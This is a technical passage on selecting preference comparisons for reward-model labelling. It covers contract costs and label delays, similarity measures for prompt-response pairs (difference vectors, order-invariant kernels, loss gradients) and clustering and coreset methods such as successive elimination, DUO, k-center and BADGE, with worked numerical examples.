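Suppose a developer has a pool of 100,000 comparisons and a contract to label 30,000 of them (30%) in six weekly batches of 5,000. Each batch is close in size to Anthropic's weekly volume and Meta's first batch. Batches under a real contract would probably grow, but equal batches keep the arithmetic simple.

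At Gleave and Irving's five minutes per judgment, labeling each comparison in a batch once takes about 417 hours, or ten people working full time for a week. Labeling each comparison three times takes 1,250 hours, or 31 people for a week. In August 2026 Surge AI's subsidiary Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work, according to Contrary Research. At those rates, six weeks of work with three labels per comparison would cost between about $190,000 and $375,000 in annotators' pay. A total price near Lambert's $500,000 is therefore plausible for general topics, though specialists would cost more.

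The composition of the pool limits how varied a batch can be. If the developer generated ten responses per prompt and kept every pair, the pool would contain only about 2,200 prompts, fewer than the 5,000 comparisons in one batch. Each batch would average more than two comparisons per prompt. The whole contract would average 13 or 14, more than the nine linearly independent comparisons that ten responses can provide for a linear last layer. A pool with one pair per prompt would avoid this, but the developer would need 100,000 prompts.

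Labels also arrive late. Suppose the developer sends each batch on a Monday, annotators work on it all week, and the vendor delivers the checked labels on the Wednesday after. The developer then has until the next Monday to retrain the reward model and select another batch.

| Batch | Sent on Monday of | Labels arrive on Wednesday of | New labels available at selection | Labels still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
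| 1 | Week 1 | Week 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Week 2 | Week 3 | 0 | 5,000 |
| 3 | Week 3 | Week 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 4 | Week 4 | Week 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | Week 5 | Week 6 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 | Week 6 | Week 7 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Batch 2 has to go out two days before the first labels arrive. The developer therefore has to use the same starting model to choose the first two batches, which make up a third of the labels it will buy. That model must have been trained on other data, such as the public preference datasets that Meta used while its own collection was getting started. Even for the last batch, the developer can train the model on only 20,000 of the eventual 30,000 labels.

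If the vendor's checks took another week, the developer would have to choose the first three batches without any new labels, and would have only 15,000 when choosing the last. If the developer instead waited for each batch's labels before sending the next, it could send a batch only every two weeks. The contract would then last about twelve weeks, and the annotators would be idle for half that time.

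Poor early labels make the delay worse. If the developer threw out half of the first batch, it would have 2,500 new labels to guide its choice of batch 3 instead of 5,000. Since outdated scores did the most harm early in the digit experiments, the developer might ask for smaller batches at first. This may suit vendors too, since they already tend to start small while they train annotators. While it waits for labels, the developer still knows which 5,000 comparisons are pending and can avoid choosing near copies of them.

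## Measuring how similar two comparisons are

To avoid near copies, a developer needs to measure how similar two comparisons are. Embeddings give distances between texts, but a comparison contains three texts (a prompt and two responses), which can be combined into one vector in several ways. The way they are combined determines which comparisons count as duplicates, and so which ones a diversity method keeps out of the same batch.

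### Four ways to represent a comparison

The simplest way to measure similarity is to embed the prompts and ignore the responses. Melo and colleagues did this in their diversity term, which estimates the entropy of the chosen prompts. They took each prompt's embedding from the last layer of a frozen language model and measured the distance to its nearest neighbours. This directly targets repeated prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, while their batches contained almost no repeats until the supply of new prompts ran low.

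A second way is to embed each response together with its prompt and stack the two embeddings into one vector. A third is to subtract one embedding from the other, which gives the difference vector. The fourth is to use the gradient of the loss, which is the difference vector multiplied by a measure of uncertainty.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how formal a text is and one for how cautious, and the pool contains three comparisons:

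| Comparison | Prompt | First response | Second response | Difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicine | (6, 5) | (6, 3) | (0, 2) |
| B | Films | (1, 3) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| C | Medicine | (7, 4) | (5, 4) | (2, 0) |

Comparisons A and B have unrelated prompts, but both test whether annotators prefer the more cautious response. Comparison C has the same prompt as A but tests their preference about formality.

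| Representation | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | Large | 0 |
| Stacked embeddings | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Difference vector | 0 | 2.8 |

With prompt embeddings, A and C are duplicates, and so are all 45 pairs that ten responses to one prompt can make. With difference vectors, A and B are duplicates. Stacking puts A closer to C than to B because it also counts what the two responses in each comparison have in common. The squared distance between stacked vectors equals half the squared distance between the difference vectors plus half the squared distance between the sums of each comparison's two embeddings. These two terms are 4 and 0 for A and C, and 0 and 58 for A and B. The sums mostly reflect topic and general style, so the second term tends to be larger in a pool with varied prompts.

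Experiments have not settled whether a similarity measure should include the responses as well as the prompt. In *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) selected single responses, not pairs, for a GPT model to score. They trained an evaluation model on the scores, used it to label a larger set of preference pairs, and trained Llama-2 7B on those pairs. With 400 scored responses, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 0.9 points when they selected by prompt embedding and by 0.04 points when the embedding also covered the response. With 4,800, accuracy rose by 1.54 points under both methods. They recommend including the response when the labelling budget is small and using the prompt alone otherwise. However, many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

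### What the difference vector cancels

The Bradley-Terry model gives a good reason to subtract one embedding from the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a shift in reward shared by all responses to a prompt cancels out under this model. With a linear last layer, whatever the two embeddings share therefore has no effect on the label. Biyik and colleagues treat the difference vector as a full description of what can be learned from a robot comparison. For a last layer that uses only formality and caution, A and B are the same question, and the same answer to either would change the weights in the same way.

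People may want caution about medicines but find it tiresome in film recommendations. A single weight for caution can't represent that, and a developer who dropped B as a copy of A wouldn't learn that people's preferences differ between the two. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers and mix topic with content, so caution about medicines may point in a slightly different direction from caution about films. The mixing can also add differences unrelated to the preference. *GEOALIGN* (2026), a method for filtering reinforcement-learning data, projects its difference vectors because the raw ones can contain linguistic variation irrelevant to the task.

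*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) provides the best evidence that difference vectors lose little information. Movva, Milli and colleagues used text embeddings to predict the labels in seven preference datasets. Differences between response embeddings predicted the labels better than stacked embeddings did, and adding the prompt did not consistently help. They suspect that responses often reveal the important details of the prompt, as when an answer restates the user's travel budget. Their result covers only subjective questions, because they removed prompts with objectively correct answers.

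A developer who doesn't want to rely on this can multiply the similarity between the prompts by the similarity between the difference vectors. Two comparisons then count as near copies only if both similarities are high, so A, B and C would be treated as distinct. However, the batch may then include a separate comparison about caution for every topic.

### The order problem

The order of the two responses is arbitrary, but swapping them in A changes the difference vector from (0, 2) to (0, −2). This sign change is correct for predicting labels, since the chance that the first response wins becomes the chance that it loses. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) assumes this property of every representation it considers. The sign change causes trouble when measuring similarity, however, because the Euclidean distance between A and its swapped copy is 4, the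 largest possible between two vectors of length 2, even though the annotator sees the same question. C, which is a different question, is only 2.8 away from A.

If a pool lists responses in random order, about half of all near copies will have opposite signs. Euclidean distance and similarities based on it will not detect these copies. One such similarity is the Gaussian exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2σ²) that Biyik and colleagues use, where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

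Movva and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each vector with a few active features, on difference vectors. When features could only be positive, the network learned the same concept twice, once for each response. Allowing negative values merged the two copies into one feature.

One remedy is a fixed ordering, such as always putting the response with the higher predicted reward first. This fails when the predicted rewards are almost equal. Suppose the current model rewards only formality, the first coordinate, and two near copies have difference vectors (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2). These vectors are 0.2 apart, but the rule swaps the responses in the second comparison, which changes its vector to (0.1, −2) and increases the distance to 4. Uncertainty-based selection also tends to choose comparisons with nearly equal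 predicted rewards. Other rules based on the difference vector also fail for some near copies. A vector that turns gradually through 180 degrees becomes its own opposite, so the rule has to switch the order of the responses at some point during the turn.

Annotators should see the responses in random order, whatever order the developer uses to calculate similarity, so that a habit of picking the first response doesn't distort the labels.

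A second remedy is to square the inner product, (d · d′)², usually after scaling both vectors to length 1. Squaring removes the sign, so with this scaling a comparison and its swapped copy score 1, while comparisons whose vectors are at right angles score 0. The result equals the inner product of the matrices d dᵀ and d′ d′ᵀ, which don't change when the responses swap places.

The third remedy is to sum a similarity over both signs:

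s(d, d′) = k(d, d′) + k(d, −d′)

Here k can be the Gaussian similarity. The sum still gives the positive semidefinite matrix that methods such as determinantal point processes need. For clustering, which needs a distance, a developer can use the smaller of ‖d − d′‖ and ‖d + d′‖.

| Measure | A and its swapped copy | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 4 | 2.8 |
| Smaller of the two distances | 0 | 2.8 |
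| Gaussian similarity, σ = 1 | 0.0003 | 0.018 |
| Gaussian similarity summed over both signs | 1.0003 | 0.037 |
| Squared inner product, vectors scaled to length 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared inner product falls slowly as the angle between two vectors grows, and is still 0.75 at 30 degrees. With the Gaussian version, a developer can choose how close two comparisons must be to count as copies, but must then tune σ.

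### The gradient of the loss

A difference vector contains no information about whether the model already knows the answer. The gradient of the training loss adds it. Let the label ℓ be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p = σ(w · d) be the predicted probability that ℓ is 1, where σ is again the logistic function. The loss is

L = −ℓ ln p − (1 − ℓ) ln(1 − p)

When the gap w · d rises by a small amount, ln p rises at the rate 1 − p and ln(1 − p) falls at the rate p. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is therefore −ℓ(1 − p) + (1 − ℓ)p, which simplifies to p − ℓ. Since the gap is w · d, the gradient with respect to the weights is

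∇L = (p − ℓ) d

The direction of this vector shows which weights the label would change, and its length shows by how much. The label isn't known at selection time, so a common shortcut, used by the clustering method BADGE, is to use the label with the higher predicted probability. The length is then ‖d‖ times the probability of the less likely label. For A, the length is 1 if p = 0.5 and 0.2 if p = 0.9. Two gradients are close if the comparisons have similar directions and similar confidence. They are also close if the model is confident about both comparisons, whatever their directions, because both gradients are then near zero.

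Swapping the two responses leaves the gradient unchanged, because it reverses the sign of both p − ℓ and d. But guessing the label can give near copies opposite gradients. If two near copies have predicted probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the guesses are 1 and 0, and the gradients are about −0.49d and 0.49d. Guessing the label amounts to ordering the responses by predicted reward, so both fail when the predicted rewards are nearly equal, which is also when the gradient is longest for a given d.

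Averaging over both possible labels removes the need to guess one. The average of ∇L ∇Lᵀ, weighted by the model's probabilities, is p(1 − p) d dᵀ, which does not depend on the sign of d. This is the comparison's contribution to the Fisher information, which *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses to choose comparisons.

Neither version separates epistemic uncertainty from label noise, so a comparison that splits annotators evenly will still have a large gradient no matter how many labels the model is trained on. A developer with an ensemble could instead scale the gradient's direction by the BALD score, which excludes label noise.

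Gradients can also cover more of the network than the last layer. For a linear last layer, the gradient of a response's reward with respect to w is the response's embedding, so subtracting the gradients for a comparison's two responses gives the difference vector. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) extends this subtraction to a language model that serves as its own reward model. It computes gradients only for LoRA weights, a small set of trainable weights added to the model. Each comparison's gradient is still 1% to 2% of the model's size, so the method compresses it to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Shorter vectors gave worse results, and longer ones did no better.

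### Which model supplies the embedding

Developers can take embeddings from a frozen language model, a sentence encoder trained to place similar texts close together, or the current reward model.

A frozen model or sentence encoder needs to process the pool only once, and distances stay comparable from round to round. However, it hasn't been trained to reflect what annotators care about, so a difference in dialect may count for as much as a difference in helpfulness. Its embeddings still contain much of the relevant information. Movva and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and condensed the differences between responses into 32 features. Predictions from these features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing. Repeating the analysis of one dataset with an open encoder, ModernBERT, produced closely matching features, which suggests that the choice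 between good sentence encoders is not critical.

Text embeddings probably miss differences in factual correctness. Movva and colleagues left out mathematics and coding questions partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Two solutions that differ in one wrong step will have almost the same embedding, and the small difference between them may not reflect the error. In the South African example, the difference vector may reflect GPT-4's caution more clearly than the correct name.

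The current reward model has learned from annotators, so its embeddings should emphasise what affects preferences. Early in a project, they may miss distinctions the model hasn't learned. If few labels involved poetry, two quite different questions about poems may have similar embeddings.

Retraining changes these embeddings. Shen and colleagues feed frozen language-model embeddings into a small network, retrain that whole network each round, and select using its last hidden layer. Vectors from before and after retraining are not comparable, because two networks can make the same predictions while representing the same inputs differently. The developer must therefore recompute the vectors for the pool and for any labelled or pending comparisons that the new batch should avoid repeating. This takes little computation with a small network on stored embeddings, but a developer who trains the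 full reward model has to run every response through it again.

Lin and colleagues argue that the choice of comparisons should depend on the model being trained. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different datasets and then trained both versions on each of three sets of preferences. One set gave the best results for one version and the worst for the other. This shows that the most useful comparisons depend on what a model has already learned, but it does not show that the model's own gradients are the best way to find them.

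### Length and style

Length is often the most visible difference between two responses, and difference vectors reflect it. Movva and colleagues found that length-like features predicted preference unless they controlled for the difference in word count. If length dominates the distances, a diversity method will spread the batch over long-short contrasts and may miss repetition in other respects. A developer can reduce length's influence by fitting a linear regression of the difference vectors on the difference in word count and keeping the residuals. Annotators will still see the lengths and may respond to them, so the reward model needs comparisons in which length varies.

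The differences a similarity measure can find also depend on how the developer generated the responses. If the responses in a pool differ only in tone, no measure can find contrasts in values. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM, which draws on 21 language models, differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Responses differed more in content in Community Alignment, where a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values.

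Text length affects gradients too. Lin and colleagues scaled every gradient to norm 1, which improved results on long-form questions but made little difference on the Reddit summaries, which vary less in length. They write in one place that longer texts have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones, so a developer would need to measure the effect on their own pool.

For all these representations, scaling vectors to the same length gives a pair of almost identical responses as much weight as a pair with an obvious contrast, even though the direction of a very short difference vector is mostly noise. Removing the shortest vectors before scaling avoids this. Scaling a gradient also discards its length, which reflects the reward model's uncertainty, so the developer has to add uncertainty back as a separate score.

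### Distances in thousands of dimensions

Distances become less informative as embeddings gain dimensions. For random unit vectors with D dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two of them averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√D. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016 and nearly all distances fall between 1.38 and 1.45, so the farthest vector is barely farther away than a typical one.

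Real embeddings are less extreme because their numbers are correlated, so they behave as if they had far fewer dimensions. The problem still affects large distances more than small ones. A near copy at a distance of 0.2 stands out when everything else is near 1.4, but the difference between 1.41 and 1.43 may be noise. Distances are therefore better for rejecting near copies than for finding the most different comparison. Methods that look for distant points may also select odd examples. Melo and colleagues warn that nonsensical prompts could score as highly diverse if their embeddings are scattered.

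Principal component analysis can restore some contrast by keeping only the directions in which the pool's difference vectors vary most, but those directions may not match anything people care about. Movva and colleagues found reliable descriptions for only about 5 of the top 32 principal components, compared with about 20 of the 32 features from their sparse autoencoder. Random projection doesn't help with contrast because it is designed to roughly preserve distances.

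### A check by hand

A developer can test a similarity measure in an afternoon, before paying for any labels:

1. Draw 100 comparisons at random from the uncertain part of the pool.
2. Find each one's nearest neighbour under the measure.
3. Read both comparisons with the distance hidden, and mark them as duplicates if the answer to one would largely settle the answer to the other.
4. Sort the 100 pairs by distance and see where duplicates become rare.

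If 80 of the 100 are duplicates, the true share for such neighbours is probably between 72% and 88%. The test can identify a poor measure but can't show which of two good ones is better, since a ten-percentage-point gap between them could be chance. The distance at which duplicates become rare is a reasonable starting point for a cut-off or for σ. If nearly all the duplicates share a prompt, the measure may be responding to topic, and the developer should look for pairs of comparisons that share a prompt but test different things.

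Duplicates that a measure misses won't show up as nearest neighbours, so the developer can test for them by adding copies of 20 comparisons with the responses swapped and of another 20 with the prompt reworded. Each copy's nearest neighbour should be its original. If the reworded copies pass this test and the swapped ones fail, the measure still depends on the order of the responses.

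## Choosing by clusters and coresets

Developers who can measure how similar two comparisons are have a simple, two-step way to keep near copies out of a batch. They first use uncertainty scores to narrow the pool to comparisons worth asking about, then use the distances between those comparisons to choose a varied batch. Most clustering methods work this way. Coreset methods usually leave out the uncertainty scores and try to cover the whole pool.

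### Shortlists and medoids

Biyik and colleagues first score each comparison on its own, as BALD does, and shortlist the highest scorers. In their robot experiments, they shortlisted 200 comparisons from a pool of 500,000, then chose a batch of 10 from the shortlist. Because the shortlist is itself a top-k selection, it contains the near-duplicates that would have filled a top-k batch, but it is twenty times the size of the batch, so it also contains some alternatives.

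Clustering avoids searching all possible batches by using only the distances between individual comparisons. Biyik and colleagues use the Euclidean distance between difference vectors d and d′. For language-model comparisons, the smaller of ‖d − d′‖ and ‖d + d′‖ is a better choice because it doesn't depend on the order of the responses.

Their medoid method divides the shortlist into as many clusters as the batch has places:

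1. Pick k comparisons as provisional centres.
2. Assign every other comparison to its nearest centre.
3. In each cluster, find the medoid, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the other members, and make it the new centre.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop changing, then send the k medoids to annotators.

The better-known k-means algorithm uses the average of each cluster's vectors as its centre. That average usually matches no comparison in the pool, so an annotator would have nothing to label.

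Medoids lie in the middle of their clusters, so the medoids of neighbouring clusters can be fairly close together. To push them apart, Biyik and colleagues also tried a boundary method, which discards every comparison inside the shortlist's convex hull and runs k-medoids on the ones on its boundary. In a plane, the hull is the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points.

The boundary step makes sense for robot tasks with a handful of features, but not for text embeddings. Three points in a plane are all corners of a triangle unless they lie on one line. Similarly, 200 vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost certainly all corners of their convex hull, so the boundary step would discard nothing. A developer could first reduce the vectors to a few dimensions, but might lose the differences that annotators care about.

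### Successive elimination by hand

Successive elimination, unlike the two medoid methods, uses the uncertainty scores after the shortlist is complete. It finds the two closest comparisons in the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until only k are left.

Suppose a shortlist has five comparisons and the batch has room for two:

| Comparison | Difference vector | BALD score (bits) |
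|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 2) | 0.53 |
| Q | (0.3, 2.4) | 0.50 |
| R | (2, 0) | 0.30 |
| S | (2.6, 0.8) | 0.41 |
| T | (1.2, 2) | 0.47 |

Three eliminations are needed:

| Step | Closest pair | Distance | Dropped | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and Q | 0.5 | Q | P, R, S, T |
| 2 | R and S | 1.0 | R | P, S, T |
| 3 | P and T | 1.2 | T | P, S |

Top-k selection would have picked P and Q, which are nearly the same question. Successive elimination replaces Q with S, which scores 0.09 bits lower but tests something else.

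The medoid method forms the clusters {P, Q, T} and {R, S}. It takes Q from the first, because Q lies between P and T, and either R or S from the second, because the two are equally central. It may therefore choose R, the least informative comparison of the five. A developer can avoid this by taking the highest-scoring comparison in each cluster, which again gives P and S.

Successive elimination beat both medoid methods in Biyik and colleagues' simulated robot tasks. Its main weakness is that an isolated comparison doesn't become part of the closest pair until late in the process, so it tends to survive even with a low score. The shortlist limits this problem because everything on it has a fairly high score. The method also needs the distance between every pair, which means 19,900 distances for a shortlist of 200 and about 50 million for one of 10,000.

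### DUO

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, added a further condition for robot learning, that a comparison should show behaviour the current policy is likely to produce. The policy is the system being trained, in this case a robot's controller. The reasoning is that a more accurate reward for movements the robot no longer makes won't improve its training. The method's name stands for diverse, uncertain and on-policy, and its steps apply these criteria in reverse order:

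1. Calculate how probable each recorded run of the robot is under the current policy. Sample from the runs with above-average log probability, favouring the most probable, then cut them into segments and pair the segments at random.
2. Discard any pair for which all three reward models in the ensemble prefer the same segment. Rank the others by the difference between the highest and lowest predicted probability, and keep the top of the list.
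3. Represent each remaining pair by its predicted reward difference at every time step. Run k-means on these sequences and take the pair nearest each cluster centre.

The number of clusters varies from round to round. Feng and colleagues set it with the elbow method, increasing the number until adding another cluster no longer makes the clusters much tighter.

They tested DUO on seven simulated tasks against five earlier methods, with labels computed from the true reward and five runs per task:

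| Task | Label budget | DUO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Walker walk | 200 | Ahead |
| Cheetah run | 200 | Slightly behind one method |
| Quadruped walk | 1,000 | Well ahead, close to training on the true reward |
| Window open | 400 | Ahead |
| Drawer open | 4,000 | Ahead |
| Door open | 4,000 | Same final success rate, reached sooner |
| Sweep into | 10,000 | Ahead |

On the door task, DUO used only about 2,760 labels, while the other methods used nearly their whole budget, which Feng and colleagues give as 4,000 in one place and 5,000 in another. In a small trial, one human annotator provided 150 labels per method to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten attempts when trained with DUO, but could hardly stand when trained with PEBBLE, the method DUO builds on.

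DUO's advantage comes only partly from clustering. Its filter also sends fewer pairs in each round, so the budget lasts longer and the later questions concern a better-trained robot. Feng and colleagues spread the other methods' questions over more rounds in the same way on the quadruped task, and those methods improved too, though DUO stayed ahead. Removing any one of the three criteria made DUO worse.

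Feng and colleagues left language models to future work, and their way of describing a pair would need to change for them. A typical reward model gives a whole response one score, so the sequence of reward differences would become a single number. Clustering on that number would group a question about medicines with one about films whenever their predicted reward differences were equal, a problem that clustering on difference vectors avoids. The varying batch size is also awkward for a developer who has booked annotators for 5,000 comparisons a week, although second choices from the larger clusters could make up a shortfall.

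### Covering the pool with k-center

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, left uncertainty out altogether. Working with images, they chose each batch so that everything in the pool would be close to something labelled. For comparisons, let L be the set already labelled or pending, S the new batch and Δ the distance. The aim is to choose the S of size k that minimises

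radius(S) = max over i in the pool of ( min over j in S ∪ L of Δ(i, j) )

The inner minimum is the distance from comparison i to its nearest labelled neighbour, and the outer maximum picks out the worst-covered comparison. This is the k-center problem, and the chosen batch is a coreset, meant to represent the whole pool.

Sener and Savarese justified the objective with a bound. If a model fits its labelled examples perfectly, and similar examples have similar label probabilities and losses, then its average loss on the pool is at most a constant times the radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The first condition is a poor match for preference data, because annotators often disagree about the same comparison, so a reward model that fits every label has learned some of the noise. Labelling the same comparison again also doesn't improve the bound, because it doesn't reduce the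 radius, even though repeated labels are useful when labels are noisy.

Finding the best S is impractical for large pools, but a simple farthest-point algorithm comes close:

1. Measure each comparison's distance to its nearest neighbour in L. If L is empty, start with any comparison.
2. Add the comparison with the largest distance to the batch.
3. Update the distances and repeat until the batch is full.

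This is sequential greedy selection with distance in place of information. Its radius is at most twice the best possible. Let r be the radius when the algorithm stops, and take the k comparisons it chose plus the remaining comparison farthest from its nearest centre. Distances to the nearest centre only shrink as the batch grows, so each choice was at least r from everything in L and everything chosen before it. The k + 1 comparisons are therefore all at least r from each other and from L. Let r* be the radius of the best possible batch. If, with that batch, one of the k + 1 comparisons is nearest to a member of L, then r is at most r*. Otherwise they share k new centres, so two of them have the same nearest centre. Both are within r* of it and so within 2r* of each other, which means r is at most 2r*.

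Starting from P, the algorithm adds S, the farthest from P of the five comparisons above. The worst-covered comparison is then T, which is 1.2 from P, so the batch has a radius of 1.2. This is 20% larger than the radius of the best batch, Q and S, which is 1.0.

If the pool also contains a sixth comparison, U, at (9, 9), in which one response is a page of broken formatting, the algorithm starts from P and takes U next. A perfect solver would also take U, because any batch without it leaves U more than 10 away from the nearest centre. The attraction to outliers therefore comes from the objective itself. Sener and Savarese handled it with an exact solver that may leave up to one in every 10,000 unlabelled images uncovered. On 50,000 images, the solver took about four minutes, compared with two seconds for the farthest-point algorithm, and made the classifier slightly more accurate. At the same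 rate, a pool of 100,000 preference comparisons could leave only ten uncovered, so developers should still filter out broken responses first.

In Sener and Savarese's experiments on three image-classification tasks, covering beat random selection and several uncertainty-based methods, but choosing cluster centres did poorly. They suspected that the initial random sample in each experiment already covered typical images well, so labelling more such images added little. The same may happen with medoids of comparisons, unless the developer first removes candidates that are close to labelled ones.

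Covering depends on how well the distances between embeddings reflect real differences in the data. In *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019), Ash, Zhang and colleagues found that covering often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network's design didn't suit the task. They attributed this to embeddings that hadn't captured anything meaningful. A reward model trained on few labels may have the same problem, so a frozen language model or sentence encoder is probably a safer source of embeddings early on. The farthest-point algorithm can then choose the first batches of a contract before any labels arrive, because it doesn't need a reward model.

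### Coresets that need labels

Researchers also use "coreset" for methods that solve a different problem, shrinking a dataset that is already fully labelled. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) separates these from methods that select data without labels, and only the latter can be used to choose which data to label.

Huggins, Campbell and Broderick (2016), in *Coresets for Scalable Bayesian Logistic Regression*, developed a method for labelled data. They look for a small set of examples, each with a weight, that reproduces the log-likelihood of the full dataset. The log-likelihood is the sum of the log probabilities that a model gives to the observed labels. If ℒ(w) is its value on all the data and ℒ̃(w) its weighted value on the coreset, they require

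|ℒ(w) − ℒ̃(w)| ≤ ε |ℒ(w)|

for every weight vector w up to a chosen length R. A model fitted to the coreset should then be close to one fitted to everything.

For a Bradley-Terry model with a linear last layer, each labelled comparison is represented in this calculation by a vector z, which is d if the annotator preferred the first response and −d otherwise. Two near copies with opposite labels therefore have nearly opposite vectors, and z can't be computed until the comparison is labelled.

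Huggins and colleagues estimate how hard each example would be to replace. They cluster the z vectors and calculate

m = N / (1 + Σ nᵢ e^(−R · distance to the mean of cluster i))

where N is the number of examples and nᵢ the number in cluster i, leaving out the example itself. They then draw examples with probability proportional to m and give each draw a weight inversely proportional to that probability. Suppose 999 comparisons form one tight cluster, a single comparison lies 5 away, and R is 1. A member of the cluster has an m of about 1, and the isolated one has an m of 129. Each draw is 129 times as likely to pick the isolated comparison as any particular member of the cluster, but gives it 1/129 of the weight.

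This weighting reduces the harm outliers can do, which k-center can't. It could save computing time for a developer with a dataset as large as Meta's 1.4 million comparisons, but it can't reduce the cost of collecting them.

### Covering language-model responses

Chen and colleagues used the farthest-point algorithm to compare their two embeddings, one of the prompt alone and one that also covered the response. Their pool had 67,200 responses, four for each of 16,800 prompts, and the algorithm chose between 400 and 4,800 responses for scoring. Neither version used uncertainty.

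The table shows the final language model's advantage, in percentage points, over one trained with randomly selected labels. The knowledge test is MMLU with five worked examples per question, and the chat test is AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges responses.

| Labels | Knowledge test, prompt | Knowledge test, prompt and response | Chat test, prompt | Chat test, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
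| 400 | −0.07 | +0.79 | +0.09 | −0.07 |
| 1,200 | +0.17 | +0.40 | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| 1,700 | +0.26 | +0.38 | +0.15 | +0.06 |
| 4,800 | +0.34 | +0.34 | −0.04 | −0.13 |

Selection helped a little on the knowledge test and not at all on the chat test, which is closer to what preference labels are for. The standard deviation between runs was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 points, larger than nearly all of these differences. The labels were also a GPT model's scores for single responses rather than human preferences. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for covering the pool. On the knowledge test, both versions still beat random selection at 4,800 labels, and the prompt-only version's advantage grew with the budget.

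### Spreading the choice over one prompt's responses

Clustering can also reduce the number of responses before a developer pairs them. In *AMPO*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) generated 32 responses to each prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them all with an existing reward model. They wanted to train the language model on one good response and several bad ones. Taking the lowest-scoring responses often produced several versions of the same failure, so they ran k-means on the response embeddings and took the lowest-scoring response from each cluster.

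They also tried a more elaborate method, Opt-Select, which picks the bad responses that minimise

Σ wᵢ · (distance from response i to the nearest pick), where wᵢ = e^(average score − score of i)

This method is a weighted form of k-medoids in which the picks shift towards low-scoring responses. Gupta and colleagues proved that it is optimal if lowering the probability of one response also limits the probability of its neighbours.

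| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst response only | 47.6% | 34.6% | 7.51 |
| Lowest scorers | 50.8% | 35.3% | 8.11 |
| Lowest scorer in each cluster | 52.4% | 39.4% | 8.12 |
| Opt-Select | 51.6% | 37.9% | 7.96 |

Plain clustering came first on all three tests, ahead of the method with the optimality proof, so the proof's assumption may not describe real language models well. Diversity mattered most on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions.

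AMPO saves training time but not labels, because the reward model has already scored every response. Its clustering step can still be used when collecting labels. If a developer groups ten responses to a prompt into four clusters and keeps one from each, the prompt contributes six comparisons to the pool instead of 45. However, the pool loses comparisons between similar responses, which the reward model may need later to tell good answers from slightly better ones.

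### BADGE

Ash and colleagues wanted a method that combines uncertainty and diversity without a shortlist or any other setting to tune. Theirs, BADGE, clusters gradients of the loss, so that a single distance covers both. For comparisons, the steps are:

1. Predict each comparison's label and compute the last layer's gradient as if the prediction were correct.
2. Choose one comparison at random.
3. For every other comparison, compute the squared distance from its gradient to the nearest chosen one.
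4. Choose the next comparison at random, with probability proportional to this squared distance. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full.

Steps 2 to 4 are called k-means++ seeding, which normally supplies starting centres for k-means. BADGE sends these centres to annotators without running k-means.

Suppose the first choice has the gradient (0, 1) and three comparisons remain. A near copy at (0.1, 1) is at a squared distance of 0.01 from it, a confidently predicted comparison at (0, 0.1) is at 0.81, and an uncertain comparison about something else at (0.8, 0) is at 1.64. Their chances of being chosen next are 0.4%, 33% and 67%. Once BADGE has chosen one confident comparison, the others become unlikely, because all confident comparisons have gradients near zero.

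The random choice also makes outliers less of a problem than in the farthest-point algorithm. If one outlier has a squared distance of 4 and 1,000 ordinary comparisons have 1 each, the outlier has a 0.4% chance of being chosen next, while the farthest-point algorithm would certainly choose it.

Ash and colleagues tested BADGE on three image datasets and four others, with several network designs and batches of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. It generally matched or beat the best alternative. Among the alternatives, diversity methods often did better in early rounds and uncertainty methods in later ones. At batches of 10,000, margin sampling fell behind BADGE and covering. All the experiments used classification tasks with reliable labels.

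BADGE needs one change to work on comparisons, because guessing the label can give near copies opposite gradients. If that happened in the example above, the near copy's gradient would become (−0.1, −1), its squared distance 4.01 and its chance of coming next 62%, up from 0.4%. BADGE would then favour the duplicates it should avoid. Ash and colleagues analyse the two-class case, but their argument relies on a determinantal point process, where a gradient's sign makes no difference. With k-means++ seeding, the developer has to use the smaller of a candidate's distances to g and −g, where g is a gradient already chosen.

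Noisy preferences also make BADGE less sensitive to uncertainty. If most predictions lie between 0.27 and 0.73, the probability of the less likely label varies only from 0.27 to 0.5, so the gradient's length may depend more on the length of the difference vector than on uncertainty. BADGE would then favour pairs of very different responses, whether or not the reward model was unsure about them.

### Shortlist size, clusters and quotas

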